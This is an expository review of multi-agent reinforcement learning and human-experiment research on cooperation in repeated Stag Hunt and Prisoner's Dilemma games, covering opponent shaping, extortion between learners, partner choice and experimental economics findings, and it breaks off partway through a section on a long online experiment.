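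Their formula for the loss of cooperation describes a learner that starts a small distance ε above the threshold p*, with a partner that explores at rate δ:

p(t) ≈ p* + ε × e^(−λδt)

Here λ is the learning rate times (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s), which in this game is 0.7 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 20%, a learner that starts at 0.80 falls to about 0.75 after 50 updates and 0.7001 after 500. It approaches the threshold of 0.70 but never goes below it, so the formula doesn't support the collapse that Ganguly and colleagues infer from it. Something else, such as a run of failed hunts, has to push the learner below the threshold.

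They also call the collapse irreversible, because below the threshold the average update always favours acting alone. But the direction of the update depends on the partner's hunting rate, not the learner's own. A learner that hunts only 10% of the time will learn to hunt more if its partner keeps hunting 80% of the time. The collapse is hard to reverse only when the partner's rate has fallen too, which may happen if both are learning.

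### Why aversion to risk raises the threshold

Ganguly and colleagues argue that making a learner risk-averse, as a designer might do to protect it from an unreliable partner, discourages cooperation. In their approximation, a risk-averse learner values hunting at its average payoff minus β times the standard deviation. Acting alone always has a payoff of 2, so its value doesn't change with β. With a partner who hunts 80% of the time, hunting has an average payoff of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. When β is 1, the learner values hunting at −1 and acts alone.

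The argument is sound, and the effect is larger than their formula suggests. They give the new threshold as

p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)) / (r_c − r_s)

which is about 0.75 in the Stag Hunt when β is 1. Solving their condition directly gives 0.94. The average gain from a more reliable partner and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so the formula shouldn't divide by that gap.

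Their alternative leaves the payoffs alone and shrinks the learner's updates when the partner is hard to predict. The learner keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts, and multiplies every update that follows a hunt by

τ = 1 / (1 + β × p̂(1 − p̂))

Updates after acting alone stay at full size. With β at 1, the multiplier is 0.86 for a partner who hunts 80% of the time and falls to its minimum, 0.80, for one who hunts half the time. In the full algorithm, β rises when payoffs fall and returns towards a target when they recover. The drawback of a higher β is that the bound on the number of training episodes grows in proportion to e^β.

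Ganguly and colleagues claim that damping lowers the threshold to about p* − βp*(1 − p*) / (r_c − r_s). For the Stag Hunt with β at 1, this is 0.7 − 0.21 / 10, or about 0.68, but their table lists 0.58. The table also lists a 17% increase in the range of partner hunting rates that favour cooperation, while the formula gives 7%.

Even the smaller change depends on what the learner compares its payoffs with. When the partner hunts 70% of the time, hunting and acting alone both average 2. If the learner's recent average is also 2, the average update after a hunt is zero, so damping it leaves the threshold at 0.70. But if higher past payoffs keep the learner's average at 4, the average update after a hunt is negative, and damping it lowers the threshold to roughly 0.65. Damping may therefore help a learner through a short run of low payoffs, but the help fades as the learner's average falls toward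 those payoffs.

### A test with a partner who does not learn

Ganguly and colleagues trained three learners for 3,000 episodes in a repeated Stag Hunt. The standard learner, which used a common policy-gradient method called PPO, ended up hunting about 63% of the time. The damped learner, with β at 1, settled on hunting, and a learner with β at −1, which enlarges updates after a hunt, settled on acting alone. In a further test that added random noise to the partner's strategy, the damped learner hunted more than 92% of the time, the standard one about 75%, and the one with β at −1 about 10%.

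The partner in the main test played a new random strategy at every step instead of learning. The random draw favored neither action, so the partner hunted about half the time on average. The experiment therefore does not test the process the theory describes, in which two learners unsettle each other.

A self-interested agent should also act alone with such a partner. It averages 2 by acting alone and 0 by always hunting, but always hunting raises the partner's average from −1.5 to 3.5, which increases the pair's total. The measure that gives the study its title compares the pair's total payoff with what they would get if the learner always played safe, so a learner can score highly by benefiting its partner and getting nothing back. It is also unclear why the damped learner settled on hunting, since its average updates should have pushed it towards acting alone once its record had caught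 up.

The labels for β are also inconsistent. In the theory, a positive β damps updates and a negative one is "risk-seeking". In the main experiment, β = 1 is "risk-seeking" and β = −1 is "risk-averse". An appendix experiment of 200 episodes reverses the labels again. In that experiment, the learner with β = 1 falls to about 50% cooperation when partner noise is 40%, although β = 1 was the setting that maintained cooperation in the other tests.

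The results could be compatible if β in the appendix measures aversion to variable payoffs rather than how strongly updates are damped. Ganguly and colleagues do present that experiment as evidence that risk aversion harms cooperation. But the risk-neutral learner in the same experiment stayed above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary learners collapse under partner noise. The warning about risk aversion has better support than the remedy, which still needs a test in which both agents learn.

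### Cooperation that lasts only until someone tries defecting

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two agents that learn together while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can retaliate. Each agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action and updates it only when the agent takes that action. The update moves the estimate towards the payoff just received plus 0.8 (the discount factor) times the agent's highest current estimate.

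In one run, the agents began with cooperation rates of 90% and 70% and soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps it broke down, and their cooperation rates then rose and fell in an endless cycle.

The delay occurs because the agents rarely try defecting, so they keep cooperating until they learn that defecting scores more. Against a steady cooperator, the estimate for cooperating moves towards 3 / (1 − 0.8), or 15, and the estimate for defecting would eventually reach 5 + 0.8 × 15, or 17. But an agent that mostly cooperates updates its estimate for cooperating far more often. By the time that estimate is 10 points ahead, the agent defects only about once in 22,000 rounds, and each defection moves the estimate for defecting only 1% of the way to its target.

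Neither agent can respond to a defection, so either could be exploited throughout. Their actions would still be almost perfectly predictable, and an observer who watched a million rounds could mistake both agents for dependable.

A higher discount factor made these learners less stable. Goll and colleagues found that both agents settled at about 23% cooperation when the discount factor was zero. Above about 0.75, all pairs except perfectly matched ones ended up cycling. Agents that don't remember the past can't reciprocate, so giving future rewards more weight only makes their estimates depend more on other estimates that are already out of date.

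Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar false equilibrium in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. Their learner usually takes the action it values most and explores at rate ε. In their one-shot game, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. If the agents start with high enough value estimates, they can keep cooperating as long as ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 29% when b = 2 and c = 1. Above that limit, they discover that defecting has a higher payoff, and cooperation disappears.

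### When noise helps learners leave defection

In other experiments, randomness made cooperation more common. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) had two learners play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both remembered the previous round. In one version, the rewards were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator, and −0.2 for being exploited.

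Three pairs of strategies were stable: always-defect, a one-round form of grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Only the last kept cooperation going after exploratory defections. Tit-for-tat was not stable. In a similar repeated game, Geng and colleagues found that a learner facing tit-for-tat switches to always-cooperate if it values the future enough, and to always-defect otherwise.

Barfuss and Meylahn first removed sampling noise by letting each learner update on its exact expected payoffs. At best, 40–50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the learners instead had to estimate their payoffs from limited batches of rounds, the share rose above 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that sampling errors can push learners out of any of the three pairs, but less easily out of win-stay, lose-shift, so more learners end up there over time.

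The gain took around 100,000 rounds with batches of a few thousand, and around a million when the learner updated after every round. It also required limited exploration. In this version of the game, when learners explore in 10% of rounds, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor exceeds 0.60. When they explore in 30%, the discount factor must exceed 0.93, and when they explore in more than about a third, no discount factor is high enough.

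Noise also helped cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Geng and colleagues started memoryless Q-learners in mutual defection and found that they switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller batches. Smaller batches have more sampling noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

These findings conflict less with the loss of cooperation than they seem to, because noise moves learners out of whichever state is easier to leave. In the Stag Hunt that Geng and colleagues used, joint hunting pays 4, hunting alone 0, acting alone while the partner hunts 2, and both acting alone 1. Its threshold is one-third, compared with 0.70 in the 5, −5, 2 game. They show that learners who rarely explore spend more time cooperating than defecting if the threshold is below one-half. In their approximation, the rate of escape from defection is proportional to

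e^(−kB/α)

where B is the batch size, α is the learning rate, and k is the square of (loss from hunting alone instead of acting alone together) / (r_c − r_s). In their game k is 1/16. In the 5, −5, 2 game it is 0.49, nearly eight times as high, so the same noise would free learners from defection far less often.

A higher learning rate makes each batch count for more, which helps learners escape defection but also lets a few failed hunts end cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found that higher learning rates sped up learning and, in some cases, reduced cooperation. Without sampling noise, cooperation was most common when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

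Memory lets a learner respond to a lapse in cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift uses memory to repair mistakes, whereas for a memoryless learner a lapse only lowers the payoff from cooperating. But memory doesn't help in every dilemma. Win-stay, lose-shift is not stable in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the success Barfuss and Meylahn report may not carry over to that game.

### When the surroundings respond to defection

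A learner's surroundings can also deter it from defecting. In another game that Geng and colleagues studied, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5 in a productive environment or by 2 in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Agents see the state of the environment but not what their partner did last.

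A defector in this game saves 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, because its partner's cooperation is then worth 2 instead of 5. Unconditional cooperation is therefore stable if the discount factor is greater than one-third. Q-learners that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. An unconditional cooperator invites exploitation in the ordinary repeated dilemma, but here its partner has reason to cooperate because the environment responds predictably to defection.

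This protection weakens in groups. Geng and colleagues studied a related game in which each extra defector raises the risk of degradation. They calculated that, for the payoffs they used, full cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. In their simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

They also trained learners to choose among whole strategies for a repeated game. The learners moved from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version. They then cycled between forgiving tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. A similar drift towards unconditional cooperation leaves evolving populations vulnerable to defectors. In these simulations, however, cooperation stayed close to 100% even though the learners kept changing strategies.

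## Training experiments in which learners shape or choose their partners

A naive learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Researchers have trained agents that instead either influence their partner to cooperate more or leave for a better one. Although these agents seek only their own payoff, many end up cooperating.

### Anticipating what a partner will learn

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), an early method for influencing what another agent learns, known as opponent shaping. A LOLA learner predicts its partner's next update and changes its own strategy to raise its payoff against the updated partner rather than the current one.

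Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two strategies, and V₁ and V₂ the payoffs they produce. The LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

Here α × ∂V₂/∂θ₂ is the partner's predicted update, a small step in the direction that most improves the partner's own payoff. That direction depends on θ₁, so the learner can influence it.

For example, suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. The partner cooperates in a share q of rounds. The learner cooperates with probability r after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected. Over a long game, the partner averages q(2r − 1) a round and the learner q(2 − r). If q never changed, the learner would do best with r at 0. But the partner will learn to cooperate more if r is above one-half, and less if r is below it. With q at 0.2 and the partner's step size α at 0.1, the learner's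 payoff against the updated partner is highest when r is 0.75. Each time the partner cooperates, it gains 0.5 on average and the learner gains 1.25. The learner has begun to extort its partner by rewarding cooperation while keeping the larger share of the gains.

LOLA requires the learner to know the partner's full strategy and to assume a learning rule for the partner. If the partner uses another rule, or is itself predicting the learner's updates, the learner's prediction of the partner's updates will be wrong.

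### How extortion turns into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) let the agent discover from experience how it influences its partner. Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of games with the same partner. A naive partner updates its strategy between games. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole series, tries to maximise its total payoff over it, and updates only at the end. It can therefore learn how its behaviour in early games affects the partner's behaviour in later ones, without knowing the partner's parameters or learning rule.

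The game has the payoffs of the example above, so two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and an exploiter gets 2 while its victim loses 1. The outcome depended on the partners an agent had in training:

| Training partners | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | The learning-aware agent extorts them |
| Another learning-aware agent, after both have learned extortion | Mutual cooperation |
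| A mix of naive and learning-aware agents | Cooperation among the learning-aware agents, even if they begin by always defecting |
| Learning-aware agents only, with no earlier training on naive learners | Mutual defection |

Two extortioners can push each other towards cooperation because each rewards the other for cooperating more. An agent in this game loses 1 each time it cooperates. If its partner responds by cooperating s more times on average, the agent gains 2s, so cooperating more is worthwhile when s is above one-half. The extortioner in the example has an s of 0.75, so two such agents both gain by cooperating more. They might both end up always cooperating after the other cooperates, and cooperating with probability 0.2 after the other defects. They would then cooperate in every round, and each would still have an s of 0.8, which is high enough to make defecting unprofitable.

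Learning-aware agents cannot start this process on their own. None of them changes its strategy during a series, so none can observe that its behaviour affects what others learn. If they all begin by defecting, they have no evidence that rewarding cooperation would bring more of it. Naive learners provide that evidence because they visibly respond to how others behave. In a mixed group, the naive learners make extortion more profitable than defection, and the other learning-aware agents make cooperation more profitable than extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that mutual unconditional defection is then no longer an equilibrium.

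The same two pressures explain why pairs of LOLA learners cooperated when they predicted only a few of the partner's updates but earned little when they predicted many. A strategy trained with 20 predicted updates extorted a new naive learner, so the low payoffs came from two agents trying to extort each other. The simulated partner starts as a copy of the real one. After a few simulated updates it still resembles an agent that is hard to extort, but after 20 it has become a compliant learner, unlike the real partner.

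### Shaping a partner that learns from many games

In practice, a naive learner usually averages over a batch of games before each update. If it learns from 100 games at a time, one action in one game has only a hundredth of the influence on its update, but the update then affects all 100 games that follow. The learning-aware agent therefore has to credit each action with

(rest of this game's payoff) / B + average payoff from later games

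where B is the number of games in a batch. An earlier method called M-FOS leaves out the division by B, which lets the immediate payoff swamp the effect on the partner. When Meulemans and colleagues trained neural networks in mixed groups, those that used the rule above cooperated with each other, while the whole group fell into defection under M-FOS. Agents can thus fail to cooperate simply because they misjudge how much influence they have.

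The networks received no label saying whether their partner was a naive learner or another learning-aware agent, so they had to infer this from its behaviour. They treated the two very differently, and with a naive learner they first encouraged cooperation and then exploited that cooperation towards the end of the series.

Learning-aware agents behaved similarly in a small grid world where agents collect apples. Apples grow only if fewer than three cells of a nearby river are dirty. Cleaning takes time and benefits both agents, and either agent can freeze the other for five steps. Two learning-aware agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly and rarely froze each other. Naive agents paired with a learning-aware one did more of the cleaning, but earned more than they did with partners trained by earlier methods. An exploited agent may therefore have no reason to leave if the other available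 partners are worse.

### Learning about a partner within one game

LOLA has to assume how its partner learns. M-FOS and Meulemans and colleagues' method avoid this assumption, but they divide agents into naive learners, which update quickly, and learning-aware agents, which update slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that one agent can be both. Their agents are neural networks that take the whole record of a game as input. During a game the network doesn't change, but its behaviour does as the record grows, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the network between games.

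Each game was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used by Meulemans and colleagues. An agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. The first used A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The second trained a model to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent used the model to simulate 15 rounds following each possible action, and slightly favoured the action with the higher simulated payoff. A 10-point advantage raised the odds of choosing an action by about a tenth. They then trained the model on the resulting games and repeated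 the process 30 times.

Averaged over ten runs, the learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods. They probably did not learn this directly from the fixed strategies, because in a long game with these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of strategies drawn at random in this way. Playing against the fixed strategies instead rewards learners for finding out what kind of partner they have and adjusting to it.

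Two more experiments support this reading. In the first, the agents received a description of their partner at the start, either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was a learner. In the second, they trained only against another learner. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. The second also changed two things at once for the predictive method, because it replaced the games used to prepare the model with random sequences of moves. The A2C agents, which had no such preparation, also defected.

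The result with labelled partners is the more surprising one, because readers might expect better information about a partner to help. An agent that already knows its partner's type has less need to respond to what the partner does, and if it doesn't respond, the partner gains nothing by cooperating with it.

### Testing the mechanism in three stages

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart to check that each step leads to the next:

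1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. When they tested it against particular strategies, it identified each one and moved towards the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted during a game.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and training then reinforced the change, so both became more cooperative over time.

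The evidence for the third stage differs by training method. Pairs trained with the predictive method moved to cooperation. Pairs trained with A2C also did at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues attribute these collapses to unstable training.

In the second stage, the predictive extortioner averaged about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 that mutual cooperation yields, while the A2C agent averaged about 1.25. But the A2C agent's behaviour over the game was irregular, and it may have found a trick that worked on one particular frozen opponent, a less general skill than extortion.

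### Why an adaptive partner is both exploitable and worth having

An agent that adapts during a game can have high response predictability even though its action predictability is low. Its moves are hard to forecast before the game because they depend on what it has seen so far. Its reactions are easier to forecast because it moves towards whatever earns the most reward against the behaviour it has observed.

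The extortioner used that regularity in the second stage. The same regularity makes the agent worth cooperating with, because a partner that rewards cooperation can expect the agent to cooperate. An agent that ignored its partner's behaviour could not be extorted, but its partner would also gain nothing by cooperating with it.

Whether the pair ends in exploitation or cooperation seems to depend on whether both agents can be shaped. The frozen agent adjusted during each game, but training never changed how it adjusted, so extorting it stayed profitable. When both agents could change, neither could keep the larger share. This resembles the slower species' advantage in the Red King model. Weis and colleagues did not measure predictability, so this account is an interpretation of their results.

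### Whether cooperation would outlast the varied partners

Once all the learners cooperate, they could become less ready to retaliate, as happens through drift in evolving populations of tit-for-tat players. The fixed strategies may prevent this, because each agent still plays half its games against them and has to recognise and respond to those that defect. If the fixed strategies were removed once the learners cooperated, training would do little to preserve the ability to deal with defectors.

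Neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues report this test. The experiment with learners alone left out the fixed strategies from the beginning, so it shows that they help cooperation start but not whether they help it last. The nearest evidence is that extortioners became cooperative in both studies when they went on to train only with each other. Gradually replacing naive partners with learning-aware ones also had some success in the M-FOS work. The A2C pairs whose cooperation later collapsed give reason to doubt that it would last.

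A direct test would be to keep training agents that already cooperate, but without the fixed strategies, and occasionally insert a defection to see whether they still retaliate.

### Choosing partners on second-hand evidence

An agent that cannot change its partner's behaviour may be able to find another partner. In earlier experiments on partner choice, agents usually knew every potential partner's last action. Leung, Turrini and colleagues tested how much of this information agents need in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026).

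In each round, every agent picks a partner, who cannot refuse, and the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A third agent, drawn at random, watches. Each agent remembers only the last move it experienced or saw from each of the others. It uses these memories both to pick partners and to decide whether to cooperate, and it learns both decisions by Q-learning. The main results are for 30 agents unless the table says otherwise:

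| What agents can learn from | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Their own games | Below 20% |
| Their own games, with the chosen agent also learning about whom to pick | Just over 40% |
| Their own games, plus a 30% chance of using full information | About 85% |
| Their own games, plus one observer per game | Over 90% |
| One observer per game, 50 agents | About 85% |
| Two observers per game, 50 agents | Over 90% |

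Having one observer per game doubles the number of moves an agent sees. An agent plays two games a round on average, one as the chooser and one as the chosen, and it also watches one game with two players in it. In a population of 30, it watches any particular agent about once in 15 rounds. In a population of 50, it does so about once in 25 rounds, or about once in 12 with a second observer per game. This fits the table, where cooperation falls in the larger population and recovers with the extra observer.

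The additional information also made agents more willing to try new partners. They picked about four different partners per episode with observers and 1.5 without. Agents who knew only their own games tended to return to familiar partners, which left them vulnerable when a partner changed its strategy.

Choosing partners also helps exploiters, because they can seek out agents that always cooperate. For the first 12,500 episodes, exploitation was about as common as mutual cooperation. Cooperation spread when tit-for-tat players became more common and defectors could no longer reliably find agents to exploit. With higher learning or exploration rates, more agents became unconditional cooperators, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. With lower rates, cooperation began to spread only at around episode 25,000.

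### Defecting at the first meeting

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) gave 20 agents no information about new partners. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could leave, and agents without a partner were matched at random. An agent could use one rule for its first round with a partner and another for later rounds.

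If everyone cooperated at a first meeting, an agent could defect, collect a payoff of 5, leave and do the same to the next partner. Most learners came to guard against this by defecting in the first round, staying anyway, and then either playing tit-for-tat or always cooperating. In later rounds, many also left partners who defected. Mutual cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes. When agents were matched at random instead, defection took over.

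Game theorists call the opening defections a hazing period. They discourage agents from changing partners, because each new partnership begins with a round in which each agent receives only 1. One round by itself is barely enough. An agent that goes through it, exploits a cooperative partner in the second round and then starts again with a new partner receives 1 and 5 in turn, which averages 3, the same as lasting cooperation. Two rounds would reduce the exploiter's average to about 2.3.

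The pool of available partners also deters exploitation. Cooperators stay together, so an exploiter looking for a new partner mostly finds agents that nobody has kept. As more cooperators pair up, a defector's outside option, the chance of finding a better partner, gets worse. Russell and colleagues observed that, late in training, defectors could exploit only each other.

More flexible agents cooperated less. When agents could use separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, most learned to defect in the first two, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder to learn which strategies paid off in the long run. Agents that defect for longer at the start deter exploiters more strongly but also have more time to give up on partners who would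 have cooperated.

### Why potential partners have to differ

Being able to leave is useful only if some other partner would be better. The same group, Russell, Leung and Turrini, showed this mathematically in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (May 2026). Each agent in their model cooperates at some rate and adjusts that rate by policy gradient. The agents do not remember past moves, and they follow a fixed rule for leaving partners instead of learning one.

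Two cooperators each get b, and defecting always earns c more than cooperating. Suppose that a pair stays together only if both cooperate, and that each episode lasts two rounds. An agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates at the population's average rate. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated as well, and partners who did so are likely to have higher rates than average. Its expected partner in the second round is therefore more cooperative than average, by an amount equal to the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Over both rounds, the average gain from cooperating is

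b × Var(x) − 2c

If all agents cooperate at the same rate, the variance is zero, and an agent that leaves its partner gets another just like it. The variance of rates between 0 and 1 is at most one-quarter, so in a two-round episode b must be more than 8c for cooperation to be worthwhile. (Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement of 4c.) In the observer study's game, b is 3 and c is 1, which does not meet either requirement. Longer episodes lower the b required, because an agent can keep a good partner for more rounds.

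A rule that keeps pairs together only when both defect produces exactly the same gain in two rounds, because it leaves defectors with worse partners than average. If agents always stay or always switch, their actions don't affect whom they play next, and the population ends up defecting.

Russell and colleagues checked the theory in simulations of 1,000 agents with a b of 3 and a c of 0.1, so an agent gives up very little by cooperating. The population split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the formula's threshold of 0.067, so chance differences that arose during learning must have helped the cooperative group form. When all agents instead began with a cooperation rate of 50%, a cooperative group appeared only if the learning rate was high enough to make their rates diverge. Noise that can ruin cooperation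 in a fixed pair can therefore help it in a population where agents choose partners, because it gives them better partners to find.

### When agents leave too slowly

Agents can learn to leave defectors and still fail to reach cooperation. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini simulated a network of 1,000 agents, each linked to about 30 others. The agents learned when to cut a link, but copied their game strategies from neighbours with higher payoffs. Early on, those neighbours were often defectors profiting from cooperators that had not yet left them. If agents copied strategies quickly and changed links slowly, defection spread before cooperators could leave. When links changed fast enough, the population reached full cooperation in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

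In populations where defection won, some agents learned to keep all their links, including those to defectors. Leung and colleagues describe this as a kind of loyalty, but self-interest can also explain it, because a replacement would probably defect too. Partner choice is therefore weakest in populations with few cooperators to move to, which is where agents need it most.

Changing links very quickly can also reduce cooperation. When the researchers made every agent follow the rule of leaving defectors, cooperators eventually cut all ties with some defectors, leaving them in isolated pairs. These defectors had no cooperative neighbour to copy, so they kept defecting.

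## Repeated games played by people and by language models

People learn from far fewer games than the programs in these training experiments do, and they bring their own habits and expectations. In economists' experiments, paid volunteers play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against anonymous partners, switching to a new partner each time a random draw ends the game. The results therefore show more about how cooperation changes in a population as its members gain experience than about a single long partnership.

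### When experience makes people more cooperative

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 games. Mutual defection paid 25 a round, defecting against a cooperator paid 50, and cooperating with a defector paid 12. The reward for mutual cooperation and the probability that a game continued after each round differed between groups. The table compares cooperation in the opening round with the lowest probability a player must assign to having a cooperative partner for grim trigger to be worthwhile.

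| Continuation probability | Reward for mutual cooperation | Minimum belief | Cooperation in the first game | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | None is high enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, the students largely ignored how long it was likely to last. With a reward of 40, they even cooperated less when the game was more likely to continue, but as they gained experience, they began to cooperate more in that case.

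If people begin with roughly accurate beliefs about each other, cooperation should grow when the share of cooperators in the first game is above the minimum belief and shrink when it is below. This rule gives the right direction in five of the six rows. The exception is the game with a continuation probability of 0.5 and a reward of 48. There, 57% cooperated at first, well above the 38% needed, but the average over all games was 39%. Some of the early cooperators may not have been reliable partners, since a player can cooperate in the first round and defect in the second.

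Groups that played the same game could also end up with very different levels of cooperation. Of the nine groups whose minimum belief was below 50%, opening cooperation had risen by the end in six and fallen in three. The most favourable game was the only one in which every group reached a high level of cooperation.

One reason is that people generalise from the partners they meet. Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their last partner had done so, although the new partner was usually someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5. In an earlier experiment, most participants could state the expected length of a game exactly, so misunderstanding the rules explains little of this. When beliefs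 are close to the minimum needed for cooperation, a few uncooperative partners or short games can push a group towards defection.

In the pooled data, the minimum belief predicted cooperation, but cooperation was high only when the minimum was well below 50%. By the seventh game, 56% of participants opened with cooperation when the minimum belief was below 50%, compared with 16% when it was higher. With a continuation probability of 7/8, 86% of participants opened with cooperation in a game whose minimum belief was about 5%, but only about a third did so in a game where it was 35%. The two games differed mainly in how much a cooperator lost to a defector. A larger loss raises the minimum belief but does not affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

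Experience also makes people respond more strongly to the prospect of future rounds. The survey fits a statistical model to the pooled data and applies it to the payoffs of a 1978 experiment. In a person's first game, raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted cooperation from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%.

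### Which strategies people settle on

In evolutionary models, cooperation decays when unconditional cooperators replace players who would retaliate. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates of the strategies people used in 17 games without errors. Most players used always-defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat in 15 of the games, and at most 8% of players used always-cooperate in 16 of them.

The exception is a game with a low temptation to defect, in which an estimated 24% of players always cooperated. Drift would produce this in a population that seldom needs to retaliate. But the estimate is also less certain there, because when few players defect, it is hard to tell who would retaliate. An experimental session also lasts only an hour or two, which leaves little time for drift.

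Win-stay, lose-shift did well in some training experiments but was never common among people. The strategy cooperates after mutual defection, which the economists who tested it had expected people to find counterintuitive.

### When players know which round is the last

If everyone knows when a game will end, cooperation should in theory unravel from the last round back to the first. Experiments had given conflicting evidence on whether people learn to play this way. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier studies and reports a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games, each against a new partner.

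The games lasted either four or eight rounds. In the easy version, exploiting a cooperator gained relatively little and being exploited cost relatively little, while in the difficult version both amounts were about twice as large or more. The changes in opening cooperation were as follows:

| Game | Minimum belief | Opening cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | About 85% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
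| Difficult, eight rounds | About 40% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Easy, four rounds | About 40% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Easy, eight rounds | About 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

In the two middle rows, where the minimum belief was about the same, people cooperated about equally often in the four-round and eight-round games. This is evidence against the explanation researchers had often given, that people cooperate in longer games because they cannot reason backwards through so many rounds. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by increasing the total gain from it, while a player who stops cooperating after a betrayal still risks only one bad round.

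Embrey and colleagues found that players in every study gradually adopted threshold strategies. Such a player cooperates until the partner defects or a planned round arrives, and then defects for the rest of the game. In games of eight or more rounds, less than half of play fit this pattern at first. By the end of the experiments, more than three-quarters did in all but one set of games.

Learning to follow a plan can look like becoming more cooperative. Suppose a player intends to cooperate for four rounds and then defect, but at first has only a 60% chance of following the plan in each round. The chance of cooperating in all four rounds is then 0.6⁴, or 13%. Once the player stops making mistakes, the first defection always comes in the fifth round, which is later than the earlier average, although the player's intentions haven't changed.

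Meanwhile, the plans become less cooperative. If a partner will defect from round 5, the best reply is to defect from round 4. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games, even as cooperation in the first round rose. A study that measures only average cooperation can therefore report an improvement while cooperation is breaking down earlier.

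To estimate how play would develop over more games, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80%, but the simulated students cooperated only in the early rounds, and cooperation was still falling. In the other three games, first-round cooperation soon dropped below 10%. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than differences between the groups of students.

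### How a cooperative minority can halt the unravelling

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer experiment, which began with high cooperation and tested whether it would last. The researchers recruited people online to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays, with random partners from the same group. The payoffs were 7 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. The 94 people who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

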